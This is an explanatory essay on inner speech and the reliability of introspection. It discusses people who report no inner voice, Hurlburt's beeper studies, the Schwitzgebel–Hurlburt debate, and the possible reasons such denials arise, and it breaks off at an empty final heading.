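# Can introspection tell whether a person has inner speech, and how could that be tested?

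## Inner speech and the people who say they have none

Inner speech is language produced silently in the mind. People also call it the inner voice, the internal monologue or thinking in words, and they describe using it to remember a shopping list, rehearse a conversation or scold themselves. Plato had Socrates define thought as a silent talk that the soul has with itself. The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in 1934 that inner speech develops from conversation. In his account, small children talk with their parents, then talk aloud to themselves while they work at a puzzle, and gradually learn to do this silently. In 1974 the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed that silent speech supports working memory, the short-term holding of information during a task. In their model, a person keeps a set of directions in mind by silently repeating the words before the memory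 of their sound fades, which takes a second or two.

Most people report some inner speech when researchers ask, and many researchers have assumed that everyone has it, but a minority of people say they have none. "I have no speech or words in my mind whatsoever," Jesse Koski, a 34-year-old living in Finland, told BBC Science Focus for its article *What your life would be like without an inner voice*. Someone else who had lost their keys might silently ask where they put them. Koski says he instead gets the bare idea that something is gone, a picture of his home and the places the keys might be, and a sense of dread.

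### Forms of inner speech

Some of the closest descriptions of inner speech come from Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. His volunteers carry a beeper that sounds at random, jot down what was in their experience just before the beep, and go through the notes with an interviewer within a day. From such interviews Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013), in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking*, distinguish inner speaking, in which the person seems to produce the words, from inner hearing, in which the words seem to arrive from somewhere else. In an example of inner speaking, a volunteer driving near campus noticed a Thai restaurant for the first time and silently said "Thai food!" to herself, in her own voice and with evident pleasure. In an example of inner hearing, a volunteer was putting on eyeliner when she heard her own voice in her head warn her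 not to poke herself in the eye. Hurlburt and colleagues compare the difference to that between talking into a tape recorder and playing the tape back, where the voice and the words are the same but hardly anyone would confuse the two activities.

They have the impression that inner speaking is much more common than inner hearing, though they caution that their volunteers do not represent any larger population. Everyday questions about the inner voice tend to ask whether a person *hears* one, so someone who speaks silently but never seems to hear anything could truthfully answer no.

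Inner speech also varies in how complete its sentences are. In an example from BBC Science Focus, a person might silently say "I must remember to thank my aunt for my socks" or only "aunt socks". Vygotsky expected this shortening, since people who talk to themselves already know what they are talking about. The single word "interview", said silently, can express worry about an appointment, hopes for it and the need to prepare. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015), a research review, describes a model that Charles Fernyhough built on this idea. In the model, expanded inner speech keeps much of the sound and turn-taking of talk aloud. Condensed inner speech loses most of both, and at the extreme it comes close to thinking in pure meanings. Inner speech is condensed by default, and people shift to the expanded form under stress or when a task is hard.

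Hurlburt's interviews fit this only in part. His volunteers mostly described complete sentences, in the same kind of words they would use aloud. But a person might also silently say that they would like a bagel with cream cheese, with a rhythmic gap in place of the word "bagel". Occasionally a person described a sense of speaking, with its rhythm and gist, but without any words.

Inner speech can be a monologue, addressed to oneself or to nobody in particular, or a dialogue, which can mix speaking with hearing. One of Hurlburt's volunteers had noticed a woman while eating in a restaurant and silently asked, "Why are you bringing this woman to my attention?" A second voice, also his own, replied that she was pretty. He experienced himself as speaking the question and hearing the answer.

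### Thinking without words

Thoughts can take forms other than words. *Unsymbolized thinking* (Hurlburt and Akhter, 2008) lists inner speech as one of the five most common features of everyday experience. The others are inner seeing (visual images), feelings, sensory awareness (attention to a color, sound or texture for its own sake) and unsymbolized thinking (having a definite thought without experiencing words, images or any other symbols).

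Their leading example is a woman they call Abigail, who is expecting a lift from her friend Julio and wonders whether he will come in his car or his pickup truck. Her thought is specifically about Julio, and about the car and the truck rather than a van or a motorcycle. Yet she reports no words such as "Julio" or "truck", and no picture of either. She finds herself wondering, and can say nothing further about how the wondering takes place.

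Many people, including some consciousness researchers, think it is impossible to experience a thought without words. Hurlburt and Akhter respond with an example from their interviews. A volunteer, Abigail, was watching a commercial for an internet provider and wondering how much cheaper it was than her cable company. When she described the thought, she worded it in several slightly different ways, always with the same meaning, whereas people who describe inner speech quickly become confident of the exact words and stick to them. Her shifting wording suggests that her experience contained no sentence for her to quote. It is weaker evidence about what her mind was doing outside her experience, and Hurlburt and Akhter take no side on that. They allow that the words might have existed too faintly or too far from consciousness for her to notice, and say that they are describing only the experience.

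### Process, experience and report

That reservation points to a distinction between the silent speech process, the experience of inner speech, and the report, which people usually overlook when they talk about the inner voice. Suppose a person reads a phone number and keeps it in mind while crossing the room. The silent speech process is the mental and neural work of retrieving the words for the digits, assembling their sounds, and perhaps preparing the movements of the tongue and lips without carrying them out. It goes on whether or not the person notices anything. The experience of inner speech is what it is like for the person to speak or hear the digits silently. The report is what the person says, or ticks on a questionnaire, when asked. It depends on introspection, the way a person judges their own current or recent experience from the inside.

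People can misreport even ordinary experience. Hurlburt's website *Inner Experience of...* follows volunteers through his beeper method, beginning with Lena, who believed that she had an inner monologue all the time. The heading over her interviews reads "Do I have internal monologue? Apparently not!" If people can wrongly claim a constant inner voice, they could in principle also wrongly deny having one, although Lena's case does not show that anyone does.

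The link between process and experience is harder to examine, and scholars define inner speech in ways that prejudge it. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough define it as "the subjective experience of language in the absence of overt and audible articulation". On that definition, a person who experiences no inner speech has none. When researchers who study working memory discuss silent rehearsal, they mean a mechanism that keeps words available rather than an experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) tries to be neutral, characterizing inner speech as a mental phenomenon tied to a natural language and "often available to introspection". The word "often" leaves open whether some inner speech is never available to introspection. Asking whether Koski might be talking to himself without knowing it requires a definition at least that broad.

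Philosophers also disagree about whether inner speech must include an imagined voice. *Inner Speech* (Langland-Hassan and Vicente, 2018), the introduction to a collection of essays, distinguishes several components that an episode of inner speech may have: something like the sound of a voice, a meaning, and a plan for (or an image of) the movements of speaking. One contributor, Christopher Gauker, argues that the sound is no part of inner speech. In his view, inner speech consists of words and sentences occurring in the brain, and people become aware of them through the imagined voice, much as they become aware of other people's talk by hearing it. Langland-Hassan argues that the sound is essential, because inner speech always seems to its owner to be in a particular language, and he thinks only its imagined sound could make it seem so. If Gauker is right, a person who reports no inner speech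 could lack only the imagined voice and still have inner speech in full. If Langland-Hassan is right, a person without the imagined sound has no inner speech, even if other language processing continues.

### How the denials came to notice

People described having no inner speech in print well before there was a name for it. Most of these accounts came from people writing about aphantasia, the lack of visual mental images, who mentioned in passing that they had no inner voice or tune in the head either. The wider public took up the question in January 2020, when a Twitter user posted as a fun fact on the 27th that some people's thoughts are like sentences they "hear", while others have "abstract non-verbal thoughts" and must consciously put them into words. He added that most people do not know the other type of person exists. Gizmodo later reproduced the post.

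The next day a blogger named Ryan Langdon wrote that learning this had ruined his day. Hurlburt reports that the post had drawn ten million views by the end of February. Langdon had asked his friends about their thinking, and CBS News reported some of their answers. One friend described her thoughts as "concept maps", and another said she saw the words in her head. In his informal poll, eighteen people said they had no internal monologue. A poll of one man's followers cannot show how common that is. The division into two types of people was also too simple, since most people mix several forms of thinking (sampling studies find inner speech in roughly a quarter of waking moments). The episode did show that many people had never discussed with others how they think. Koski had assumed that the voiced thoughts of film characters were a dramatic effect until he learned from an online video that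 other people have an inner voice.

In *Anauralia*, Hinwar and Lambert (2021) proposed the title word for a lack of auditory imagery of any kind, whether of voices, music or other sounds. They asked 128 people to rate how vividly they could imagine sounds, from 1 to 7 on 14 items, and counted an average of 2 or less as anauralia. Twenty-nine people met this criterion, and 25 of them chose the lowest rating, meaning no image at all, for every item. Twenty-eight of the 29 also reported little or no visual imagery. Hinwar and Lambert recruited partly through Facebook groups for people with aphantasia, so these numbers don't show how common anauralia is in the population.

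Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) proposed the narrower term "anendophasia" in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* for a lack of the experience of inner speech. They chose the word, from Greek roots for "lack", "inner" and "speech", in consultation with people who say they have no inner speech. They rejected "anauralia" because many people who report no inner speech say they can still imagine music, and because inner speech can involve a feeling of articulating words as well as a sound. Someone who can imagine music but does not experience inner speech would have anendophasia without anauralia. Koski, who says he cannot play music back in his mind either, seems to fit both terms.

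Nedergaard and Lupyan hoped that naming the lack of inner speech would help research, as "aphantasia" had done for visual imagery, and help people recognize themselves. Fernyhough told Scientific American, in *Not Everyone Has an Inner Voice Streaming through Their Head*, that a label might lead people to treat a normal variation as a condition. He also objected that the study's low group had only scored in roughly the bottom fifth on one questionnaire, which is "by no means an absence of inner speech". Nedergaard and Lupyan concede that many of the low scorers reported having some inner speech. They found that this group did worse on tests of verbal memory and rhyming, and take that as a sign that the reports reflect something real. But they say they cannot tell from their measures whether low scorers differ in the processes behind inner speech or only in their awareness of what those processes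 produce.

Individual denials of inner speech have become harder to dismiss. Mel May, an Australian video producer in New York, told her family that she had no voice in her head, and her father answered, "You are lying". According to *'I don't have a voice in my head'* (Lawler, 2025), a report for the news agency AFP, he believed her once she began working with psychologists who agreed with her. One of them was Hurlburt, who used a beeper to study her experience and found nothing in particular in it at most of the sampled moments. Hélène Lœvenbruck, a French specialist on inner speech, told Lawler that until very recently she had thought everyone had an inner voice, and that Hurlburt's work and the discovery of aphantasia had changed her mind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on inner speech now describes it as likely that some people do not engage in inner speech at all,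 but notes that current methods are probably not good enough to detect them.

May's case went further than most, because someone trained her to report on particular moments and questioned her closely about them. This made a slip of the tongue or a misunderstanding of the question much less likely, but the result was still a report. A person who produces no inner speech and a person who produces it without introspection revealing it would both sincerely say the same thing, so the report alone cannot tell them apart. The evidence that could do so has to come at least partly from outside the report, such as a kind of memory error that only silent rehearsal would cause, or a trace of speech in the muscles or the brain. Such evidence bears most directly on the process, however, and its bearing on the experience is open to argument. The question is therefore how much a denial like Koski's or May's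 establishes on its own, and what could confirm or correct it.

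## Arguments for and against trusting introspection about inner speech

How far we should trust a denial of inner speech depends on how well people judge their own experience. Descartes thought he could doubt the existence of the physical world but not what he seemed to see and feel. Few philosophers now think such judgments are immune to error, but most still assume that a person who reflects carefully will get the main features right. If that assumption is true, May's denial settles what her experience is like and leaves open only what her mind does without her noticing. If it is false, she could experience silent words and still sincerely deny it.

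### Mistakes about present experience

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, rejects that assumption. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007), he argues that people make large mistakes about their current experience, even when they are calm and trying hard. Most people he asks say that a wide area in front of them looks sharp and detailed all at once. He suggests that they draw a playing card without looking at it, hold it at arm's length off to one side, and move it slowly inward while staring straight ahead. They are surprised at how close to the center the card must be before they can tell a jack from a queen. The eye picks up fine detail only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length.

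Schwitzgebel concedes that the card shows only how poor side vision is, and that things could still look sharp to the person. So he also asks people to move their eyes normally while noticing how things look outside the spot they are looking at. Most then decide that their first answer was wrong. He suspects that they had glanced at the stapler, then at the pen, found each one clear, and concluded that everything was clear at once. Geurts (2023), in *Why folk-psychology is not about the mind*, compares this kind of mistake to concluding that a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever one opens the door. People can easily make the same mistake about inner speech, since a person who wonders "Am I talking to myself?" may silently say those words in the act of checking. But this would lead people to overestimate their inner speech, so it does not explain why anyone would deny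 having it.

Schwitzgebel's other main example is thinking. At a summer seminar in 2002, philosophers of mind spent a week discussing whether thinking has an experience of its own, beyond any images, silent words and feelings that accompany it. In a poll at the end, seventeen said it does and eight said it does not. They had been thinking all week, so they had plenty of examples to examine. Schwitzgebel argues that unless their minds differ enormously, some of them were wrong about something that happens in their minds constantly.

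He doubts that minds differ that much. He compares them to feet, which may be bony or fat but all have skin on the outside and a stout bone at the heel. Two people who walk into a room behave in similar ways and have nearly the same physiology, so he finds it hard to believe that their experiences differ as much as those of two species. He would think otherwise if the differences in people's reports went along with large differences in their bodies or test performance.

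The dispute about inner speech is over whether people differ that much. Koski and someone who reports a constant inner monologue contradict each other only if their minds are alike, so their disagreement can't show that Koski is mistaken unless one already assumes he is like everyone else. Schwitzgebel's concession suggests looking for differences in performance or physiology that match the reports. The lower verbal memory scores that Nedergaard and Lupyan found are a modest example.

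Schwitzgebel also doubts introspection about inner speech in particular. He describes his own inner speech as "slipping my grasp" when he examines it. He is not always sure whether a thought that seems to be in words was really wordless, whether silent speech includes a feeling of moving the mouth, or whether inner speaking feels any different from inner hearing. He makes an exception for words that people silently say on purpose, because they can hardly miss doing so. His doubts concern the speech that comes to people during the day without their trying, which is usually what they mean when they say that they have no inner voice.

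The philosophers Anna Giustina and Uriah Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, reply that the case against introspection can confuse being aware of an experience with being aware *that* the experience has some feature. People might be well acquainted with their experiences and still describe them badly. But "there were no words in my mind" is a claim that an experience lacked a certain feature, so this reply does not support trusting a denial of inner speech.

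Confidence also adds little to the credibility of a person's denial that they have inner speech. Schwitzgebel suspects that people feel sure about their experience because nobody shows them they are wrong. A driver who misjudges a distance hits the curb, but nothing comparable happens to someone who misdescribes a thought. Moore (2016), in *The Experience of Reading*, a dissertation supervised by Schwitzgebel, likewise concludes that people's confidence in such reports is high whether or not the reports are accurate.

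### Experiments on explaining choices

Psychologists who distrust self-reports often cite experiments on the reasons people give for their choices, rather than on inner speech. The best known are in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all said no when asked whether it could have had an effect.

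In another study, students memorized pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which Nisbett and Wilson expected to make them think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Learning such pairs doubled the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 percent. Students who said "Tide" explained that it was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only read a description of a study tended to give the same explanations as its participants. This suggests that the participants were working out what would plausibly influence a person in that situation, rather than consulting any inside information.

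In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an effect they called choice blindness. They showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. On three of these trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed 13 percent of the swaps immediately, and at most about a quarter when later suspicions are counted. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to details, such as earrings, that only the wrong face had.

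These experiments are weaker evidence about inner speech than their fame suggests. The stocking and detergent experiments tested whether people know the causes of their choices, and those causes may never have been part of anyone's experience. Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know what they are attending to and what their current sensations are. Schwitzgebel says that not knowing why one chose a pair of socks is quite different from not knowing what one sees when looking at them, which is why he needs examples like the playing card. The philosopher Rik Peels makes a similar objection to the evidence that people fail to notice unexpected objects or changes in a scene. He argues that the experiments cited against introspection either do not involve introspection or do not show that it is unreliable.

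Choice blindness comes closer, since people can be wrong about a choice they made seconds earlier and give reasons for it without any sense of guessing. But the experimenter had just given the participants false evidence. In research on inner speech, the nearest parallel would be an interviewer who assumes that a thought was in words and asks what the words were. A volunteer might then supply some. Denials of inner speech are harder to explain this way, because people commonly assume that everyone has an inner voice, so someone filling in what seemed plausible would usually claim to have one. The exception would be someone who had already decided, perhaps after reading a viral post, that they had no inner voice.

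### The debate between Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel

Hurlburt is as suspicious as Schwitzgebel of people's general claims about their experience. He reports in *On Investigating Inner Experience* that newcomers to his beeper method offer theories about themselves or describe the wrong moment, so he discards everything from their first day. They also use "I was saying to myself" for experiences that involve no speech. For example, someone who reports saying to themselves that a man is a jerk may only have felt angry. Hurlburt thinks one reason is how children learn such words. They hear adults say "I'm thinking" and attach the word to whatever goes on most often in their own minds, which may be silent speech for one child and pictures or feelings for another.

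Unlike Schwitzgebel, Hurlburt believes that practice can fix this. *Naive Introspection in the Philosophy of Perception*, an article on how philosophers use introspection, distinguishes people's access to their experience from the method they use to access it. In those terms, Hurlburt thinks people have good access but usually use a bad method. When a new volunteer reports saying something silently but cannot recall the words, his interviewers tell them not to worry, and to notice the words next time if a beep sounds while they are speaking silently. Such volunteers often stop reporting inner speech on later days.

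This could mean that they have learned to tell speech from anger, or that they have learned to expect awkward questions whenever they mention speech. Hurlburt admits that his team may have led people to underreport inner speech, says he has no data to prove otherwise, and would like independent researchers to repeat the work. Geurts argues that biased interviewers would push everyone's reports in one direction, whereas the reports vary widely from person to person. This defense is weak, because interviewers could make everybody report somewhat less inner speech and still leave large differences between people.

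The two men tested their disagreement by interviewing a volunteer together. *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007) prints the interviews with a woman they call Melanie, with their arguments about her answers in boxes alongside. At her first beep, Melanie had been unpacking a chair that her university had sent her. The chair had a family tree attached for recording who would inherit it, and she was thinking that it was funny to have to plan this so soon. She reported hearing the thought in a woman's voice, smoother and lower than her own, and said that she heard this voice whenever she was thinking.

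Hurlburt says Melanie's later samples undermined her claim to hear the voice all the time, but he doesn't count this against her, because he expects such claims to be wrong. Schwitzgebel wonders whether her false theory about herself also shaped her report of that particular moment, however confident and detailed it was. Even Hurlburt doubted that she had the exact words right. She wavered between the past and present tense, so he thought she was probably not reporting the thought as it had occurred. He regards much of what people say on a first day as unreliable and was mainly teaching her what to notice next time.

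Schwitzgebel then tried to observe his inner speech while walking across campus. He seemed to produce each sentence twice, once in forming the intention to say it and again in saying it, and he could not tell whether the first was inner speech. Hurlburt replied that deliberately observing one's inner speech disturbs it, and that using a beeper would have avoided much of the confusion.

Schwitzgebel also worried that people might reconstruct their experiences after the fact. Melanie might notice after a beep that the bathroom floor was cold and infer that she had been feeling the cold a moment earlier. Hurlburt answered that Melanie could say only that she tried not to do this. Similarly, a person has to put a thought into words to write it down, and may then assume those words were in the thought from the beginning. This too would likely lead to a false report of inner speech.

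Schwitzgebel ended the book unconvinced, comparing Melanie's reports to eyewitness testimony, which is often wrong. Hurlburt stressed that his method deals with brief, randomly chosen moments and that nobody had a better method. Weisberg's review of the book concludes that the central question remains unresolved, partly because the two had different aims. Hurlburt thinks pressing people for fine detail ruins their ability to observe, while Schwitzgebel cares about those details.

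Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel agree about part of Melanie's report. Schwitzgebel was tentatively willing to believe that, at about the time of the beep, she had a thought with roughly the content she described, along with some amusement. This concession does not cover the inner voice. Hurlburt considers whether a thought came in words to be a broad feature that a trained person can report, but Schwitzgebel thinks people can get it wrong even when they know perfectly well what they were thinking about. A denial of inner speech is a claim about this same feature, so their agreement about Melanie's thought does not extend to such denials.

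### Checking introspection from outside

An independent measure of inner speech would settle such disputes, but it is hard to see how researchers could get one. Suppose some pattern of brain activity appears whenever people talk silently to themselves. Researchers could know this only because participants said they were talking silently at the time. If introspection is unreliable, the evidence linking the pattern to inner speech is unreliable too. Schwitzgebel raised this point in a discussion under his blog post *Consciousness While Reading* (2008). He wrote that activity in brain regions that handle words may not be enough for a conscious experience, so research cannot avoid "some kind of touch-down in self-report".

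The people who developed thermometers had a similar problem, because they had no accurate thermometer to compare theirs with and had to start from touch. They took a sealed tube of liquid seriously because the liquid rose in water that felt hotter. But once they trusted the tube, they could use it to correct touch. If a person holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The tube gives a single reading, and people trust it over their hands.

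The thermometer makers also needed to choose between instruments that disagreed. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how the French scientist Henri Victor Regnault did this in the 1840s without first knowing the true temperature, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed well, so he preferred air.

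Researchers could treat inner speech in much the same way, starting with cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as silently saying a syllable when a light comes on. If a bodily or brain measure reliably changes when people do this and not otherwise, researchers could apply it to harder cases, such as a wandering mind, and sometimes trust it over a careless report.

The comparison fails in two ways. First, many people can put a hand in the same water, but only one person has any given experience. Second, researchers would have calibrated the measure on people who say they have inner speech. If the signal then appeared in Koski, he might be having an experience that he overlooks, or his brain might be preparing words without any experience. The measure could not distinguish these possibilities, because the people used to calibrate it had both the process and the experience.

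One common reply to the problem is that several imperfect measures can support one another. Suppose, for example, that 5 percent of people have no inner speech, and that a test gives the right answer for 80 percent of people who have inner speech and 80 percent of people who don't. Of 1,000 people, the test will correctly pick out 40 of the 50 who have none, but it will also wrongly pick out 190 of the other 950. So someone the test picks out has only about a 17 percent chance of lacking inner speech. If a second, equally good test agrees, the chance rises to about 46 percent, and if a third also agrees, it rises to about 77 percent.

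This works only if the tests' errors are independent. If the same misunderstanding of the phrase "inner voice" affects all three, the second and third add nothing, and the chance stays at 17 percent. Hurlburt likewise argues that a larger sample averages out random errors but not a bias that everyone shares. A questionnaire and an interview may well share such a bias, since both depend on how a person understands the question. A memory test is more useful because it can go wrong for different reasons.

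People's reports of their inner experience often don't match their performance on tests. Moore asked people whether they experienced an inner voice, visual images or the words on the page while reading, and gave them tests where he thought each experience should make a difference. In two of his five experiments, one of them with 1,236 readers, he found no significant correlation between the reports and the test scores. In another, people who reported more imagery did worse at mentally folding a sheet of paper. A skeptic would say the reports were wrong, while Moore suggests that these broad kinds of experience have little effect on what people can do. He may also have chosen the wrong tests. His results alone cannot show which explanation is right.

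Hurlburt objects to making such correlations the standard. In *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, a commentary on Nedergaard and Lupyan's study, he separates validity, whether a measure relates to other measures as expected, from fidelity, whether a description matches the experience. He regards anendophasia as a matter of experience, so his standard is fidelity. The distinction is sound, since a person could describe their experience perfectly and still score like everyone else on a memory test. But it does not help an outsider identify which descriptions are accurate. Untrained readers in a study by Moore and Schwitzgebel reported inner speech about twenty times as often as Hurlburt's trained readers reported silently speaking the text, and Hurlburt does not claim to have proved that his lower figure is better.

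### Whether inner speech is an easy case

Introspection could be poor in general and still be good enough for inner speech. Even Schwitzgebel accepts that people can hardly go wrong about a sharp pain or the color of a bright red object right in front of them. Hurlburt regards inner speech, when it occurs, as "among the easiest phenomena for participants to describe". This is presumably because inner speech has definite words, which a person can quote and an interviewer can ask about.

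Inner speech seems easy to report when it is a complete sentence such as "I do not want to go", especially if a beep arrives in the middle of it. It is less clear whether condensed inner speech is easy to report. People also need to understand the question, and Hurlburt's own beginners say "I was saying to myself" about feelings. Reporting inner speech is probably easy for a trained person describing a single moment, but fairly hard for an untrained person summing up a lifetime.

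A person may be right that they heard an inner voice but wrong about what it is. Endicott (2024), in *Inner speech and the body error theory*, proposes that the inner voice is a kind of illusion that the brain makes out of real events in the body. Researchers can detect slight activity in the speech muscles when people talk silently to themselves. Endicott cites a study in which the lips were active when people silently read the letter P but not T, and the tongue when they read T but not P. Quiet sounds are also always present, such as the person's own breathing, which is faint but audible at about 10 decibels. Endicott suggests that the brain senses the muscle activity and the sounds together and combines them into the impression of a voice.

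He compares this to the McGurk effect. When people hear a recording of "ba" while watching a face say "ga", many of them hear "da". On his theory, the sound of breathing out might similarly combine with the muscle pattern for "da", so that the person seems to hear "da" inside their head. The person would then be mistaking a sound and muscle activity, both outside the mind, for a voice inside it.

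Endicott's evidence is indirect. The muscle activity is well documented, but it could be a side effect. On the more common view, the brain simulates speech and suppresses most of the movement, and the remaining muscle activity contributes nothing to the experience. If Endicott is right, the brain must detect this activity and use it, so interfering with sensation from the mouth should weaken or distort the inner voice, whereas it should make no difference if the activity is only a side effect.

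If the theory is true, it does little to undermine reports of inner speech. People who look at two lines of equal length with arrowheads at the ends can truthfully say that one looks longer, and a person could likewise truthfully say that they seemed to hear a voice. *Cognitive Phenomenology*, an essay on The Brains Blog, takes a similar middle position, that introspection can reveal the observable side of experience without revealing its underlying nature. On this view, a report of an inner voice would be good evidence that the experience occurred but poor evidence about what produced it.

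Endicott applies his theory only to people who experience inner speech, and he thinks a significant number do not. Most of the percentages he cites for this are shares of sampled moments rather than of people, so they cannot show how many people never experience it. But his theory does allow for such people. If someone's brain did not mix the muscle activity with the sounds, their mouth could make its small movements without producing an inner voice. They would be correct to deny hearing one, even though a sensor on the tongue would still pick up signs of silent speech.

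## Why someone might report no inner voice

Endicott's theory is one explanation of how someone could sincerely deny having an inner voice, but there are others. Five people might each walk to a shop to buy milk, rice and soap without a written list, come home with the right things, and sincerely answer "no" when a researcher asks whether they have an inner voice.

### Five people who answer no

The absence explanation is that a person who reports no inner voice really has none. Nora, for example, produces no silent speech. On the way to the shop she pictures the shelves, or simply knows what she needs, and her brain prepares the word "milk" only when she is about to say it aloud. InDaily's *Most of us have an inner voice* (2020), published during the debate on Twitter, describes one theory of how this could happen. Silent speech uses much the same brain network as talking aloud, but talking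 aloud also needs the motor cortex, which moves the tongue and lips. According to the theory, some people may be unable to use the network without also activating the motor cortex, so they could say words aloud but never silently. The article offers no evidence for this theory.

Psychologist Alain Morin doubts that many people are like Nora. In Mount Royal University's *Do we all have a 'little voice' in our head?*, he argues that a real lack of inner speech should cause poor planning, memory problems, weak self-control and trouble naming one's own emotions. Stroke patients who lose their inner voice report such difficulties. But a stroke can also damage other abilities, and it suddenly removes an inner voice the patient has relied on for decades. Nora has had her whole life to find other methods, and Morin acknowledges that people like her may have done so.

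Tom's brain keeps the sounds of the three words active all the way to the shop, but he experiences none of this. When he reaches the dairy shelf, he just finds that he wants milk. InDaily describes this possibility as a theory of "poor introspection", in which everyone produces inner speech but only some people are conscious of it. The name does not fit Tom well, because if he experienced no words, his introspection was accurate.

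Priya silently says "milk, rice, soap" and experiences herself saying it, but her report leaves it out. She may have been watching the traffic and never noticed the words, or noticed them and forgotten them by the time the researcher asked. Or she may remember the episode as picturing the list. Morin suggests that people who deny inner speech may be "unaware of their inner verbal experiences" or may mistake them for sensations or images. Tom's and Priya's cases together make up the access explanation, in which the person produces inner speech but does not know it.

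One participant in *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, a study of people who had lost some of their language, sometimes saw words in his head, as if on a teleprompter, instead of hearing or saying them. Someone like him could deny having an inner voice although his thoughts were full of words. His description may not be fully reliable, because he was unaware of his language difficulties.

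The philosopher Peter Carruthers has suggested that people who report wordless thoughts may be using words without realizing it. Hurlburt thinks people more often make the opposite mistake, because they equate thinking with talking to themselves. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique, in *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*, side with Hurlburt. They point out that volunteers who report wordless thoughts recognize inner speech at other moments, so Carruthers would have to explain why they miss it only some of the time. The volunteers are also surprised by their wordless thoughts, which would be odd if they had made them up. This is a good defense of people who report both kinds of thought, but it helps Koski less, because he never reports inner speech and so has not shown that he would recognize it.

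Karl speaks to himself silently and knows it. When a researcher asks whether he has an inner voice, he says "no" because he takes "voice" to mean a sound he could hear, like a radio playing in his head. He is right about his experience, but he and the researcher have misunderstood each other. In Technology Networks' *Inner Speech, Internal Monologues and "Hearing Voices"*, Fernyhough says he avoids the term "inner voice" because it is "very vague and fluffy and hard to pin down".

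Ines usually remembers things without words, as she did on this trip, but silently repeats a phone number a few times a month. The question allows her to answer only "yes" or "no", and "no" seems closer to the truth. Fernyhough objects that the low scorers in Nedergaard and Lupyan's study had little inner speech rather than none, which would make them like Ines. Lind (2025) makes a similar point in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, calling the study an original contribution but finding no compelling evidence in it that anyone lacks inner speech completely.

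### What "having no inner speech" means

Neither Nora nor Tom experienced any words on the way to the shop. Nedergaard and Lupyan define anendophasia in terms of experience, so if the two are always like this, Tom has it as fully as Nora does. If researchers instead used the term for a lack of the silent speech process, Nora would have it and Tom would not, although his experience would be the same.

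| Person | Silent speech process | Experience of inner speech | Anendophasia, if it means no experience | Anendophasia, if it means no process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora (no silent speech) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tom (unconscious silent speech) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Priya (missed, forgotten or misclassified) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Karl (takes "voice" literally) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
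| Ines (rarely, reported as never) | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |

Some apparent disagreements disappear once people say which definition they are using. The theory that everyone produces inner speech and the claim that some people never experience it could both be true. The psychologist Ethan Kross uses a very broad definition in Discover's *Scientists Aren't Sure How the Inner Voice Works*. He says virtually everyone can hold a phone number in verbal working memory, and by that criterion probably everyone has some sort of inner voice. Koski could agree and still say that he has no words in his mind.

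Tom's case is possible only if inner speech, or something very like it, can be unconscious. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough define inner speech as a "subjective experience" of language without audible articulation, which seems to exclude this. Peter Langland-Hassan argues in his own review, also called *Inner Speech* (2021), that they did not intend that, and that most cognitive scientists do not assume inner speech must be conscious. But he finds the definition hard to repair. Without "subjective experience", it would include the words on a printed page. Requiring the language to be inside the mind would exclude those words, but some theories hold that people also talk silently while they talk aloud, because the brain uses a silent version of each sentence to predict and check the spoken one. To allow for this, the definition must also drop "without audible articulation", which leaves only "inner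 language", and that could cover any processing of language.

Langland-Hassan concludes that definitions of inner speech should be provisional. They should list the features by which people recognize it, and leave open which of those features every instance has.

His argument also shows how the claim that everyone has unconscious inner speech can become trivial. Anyone who follows a conversation processes language, mostly without noticing how. If that counts as inner speech, Koski has it, but so does everyone who understands a sentence. The claim is interesting only if Koski's brain does what other people's brains do when they experience inner speech. It would have to choose particular words and assemble their sounds when he is neither listening nor about to speak.

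There is some reason to think inner speech could occur without being experienced. Some theories of how people check their own speech imply that silent speech accompanies ordinary talk, yet people do not usually notice a second voice. Similarly, people with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, say they see nothing in part of their view but can guess accurately what is there. Many scientists take this as perception without experience, though some think these people have conscious vision that is very poor.

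Silent speech also has several stages, from forming a message to planning the movements of the mouth, so a brain could carry out only some of them. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique propose that unsymbolized thinking is inner speech that the brain abandons before it sends any commands to the mouth. They cite a volunteer called Dorothy, who was dragging her feet down a hallway when she had the thought "Pick up your feet—it sounds like an old lady". She experienced no words, but she insisted that "pick up your feet" was closer to her thought than "I should pick up my feet", and "it sounds" closer than "I sound". Vicente and Martínez-Manrique argue that these distinctions suggest the thought already had the grammar of her language. If they are right, a person could fall between Nora and Tom by starting many silent sentences without finishing any.

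### Judging that something was absent

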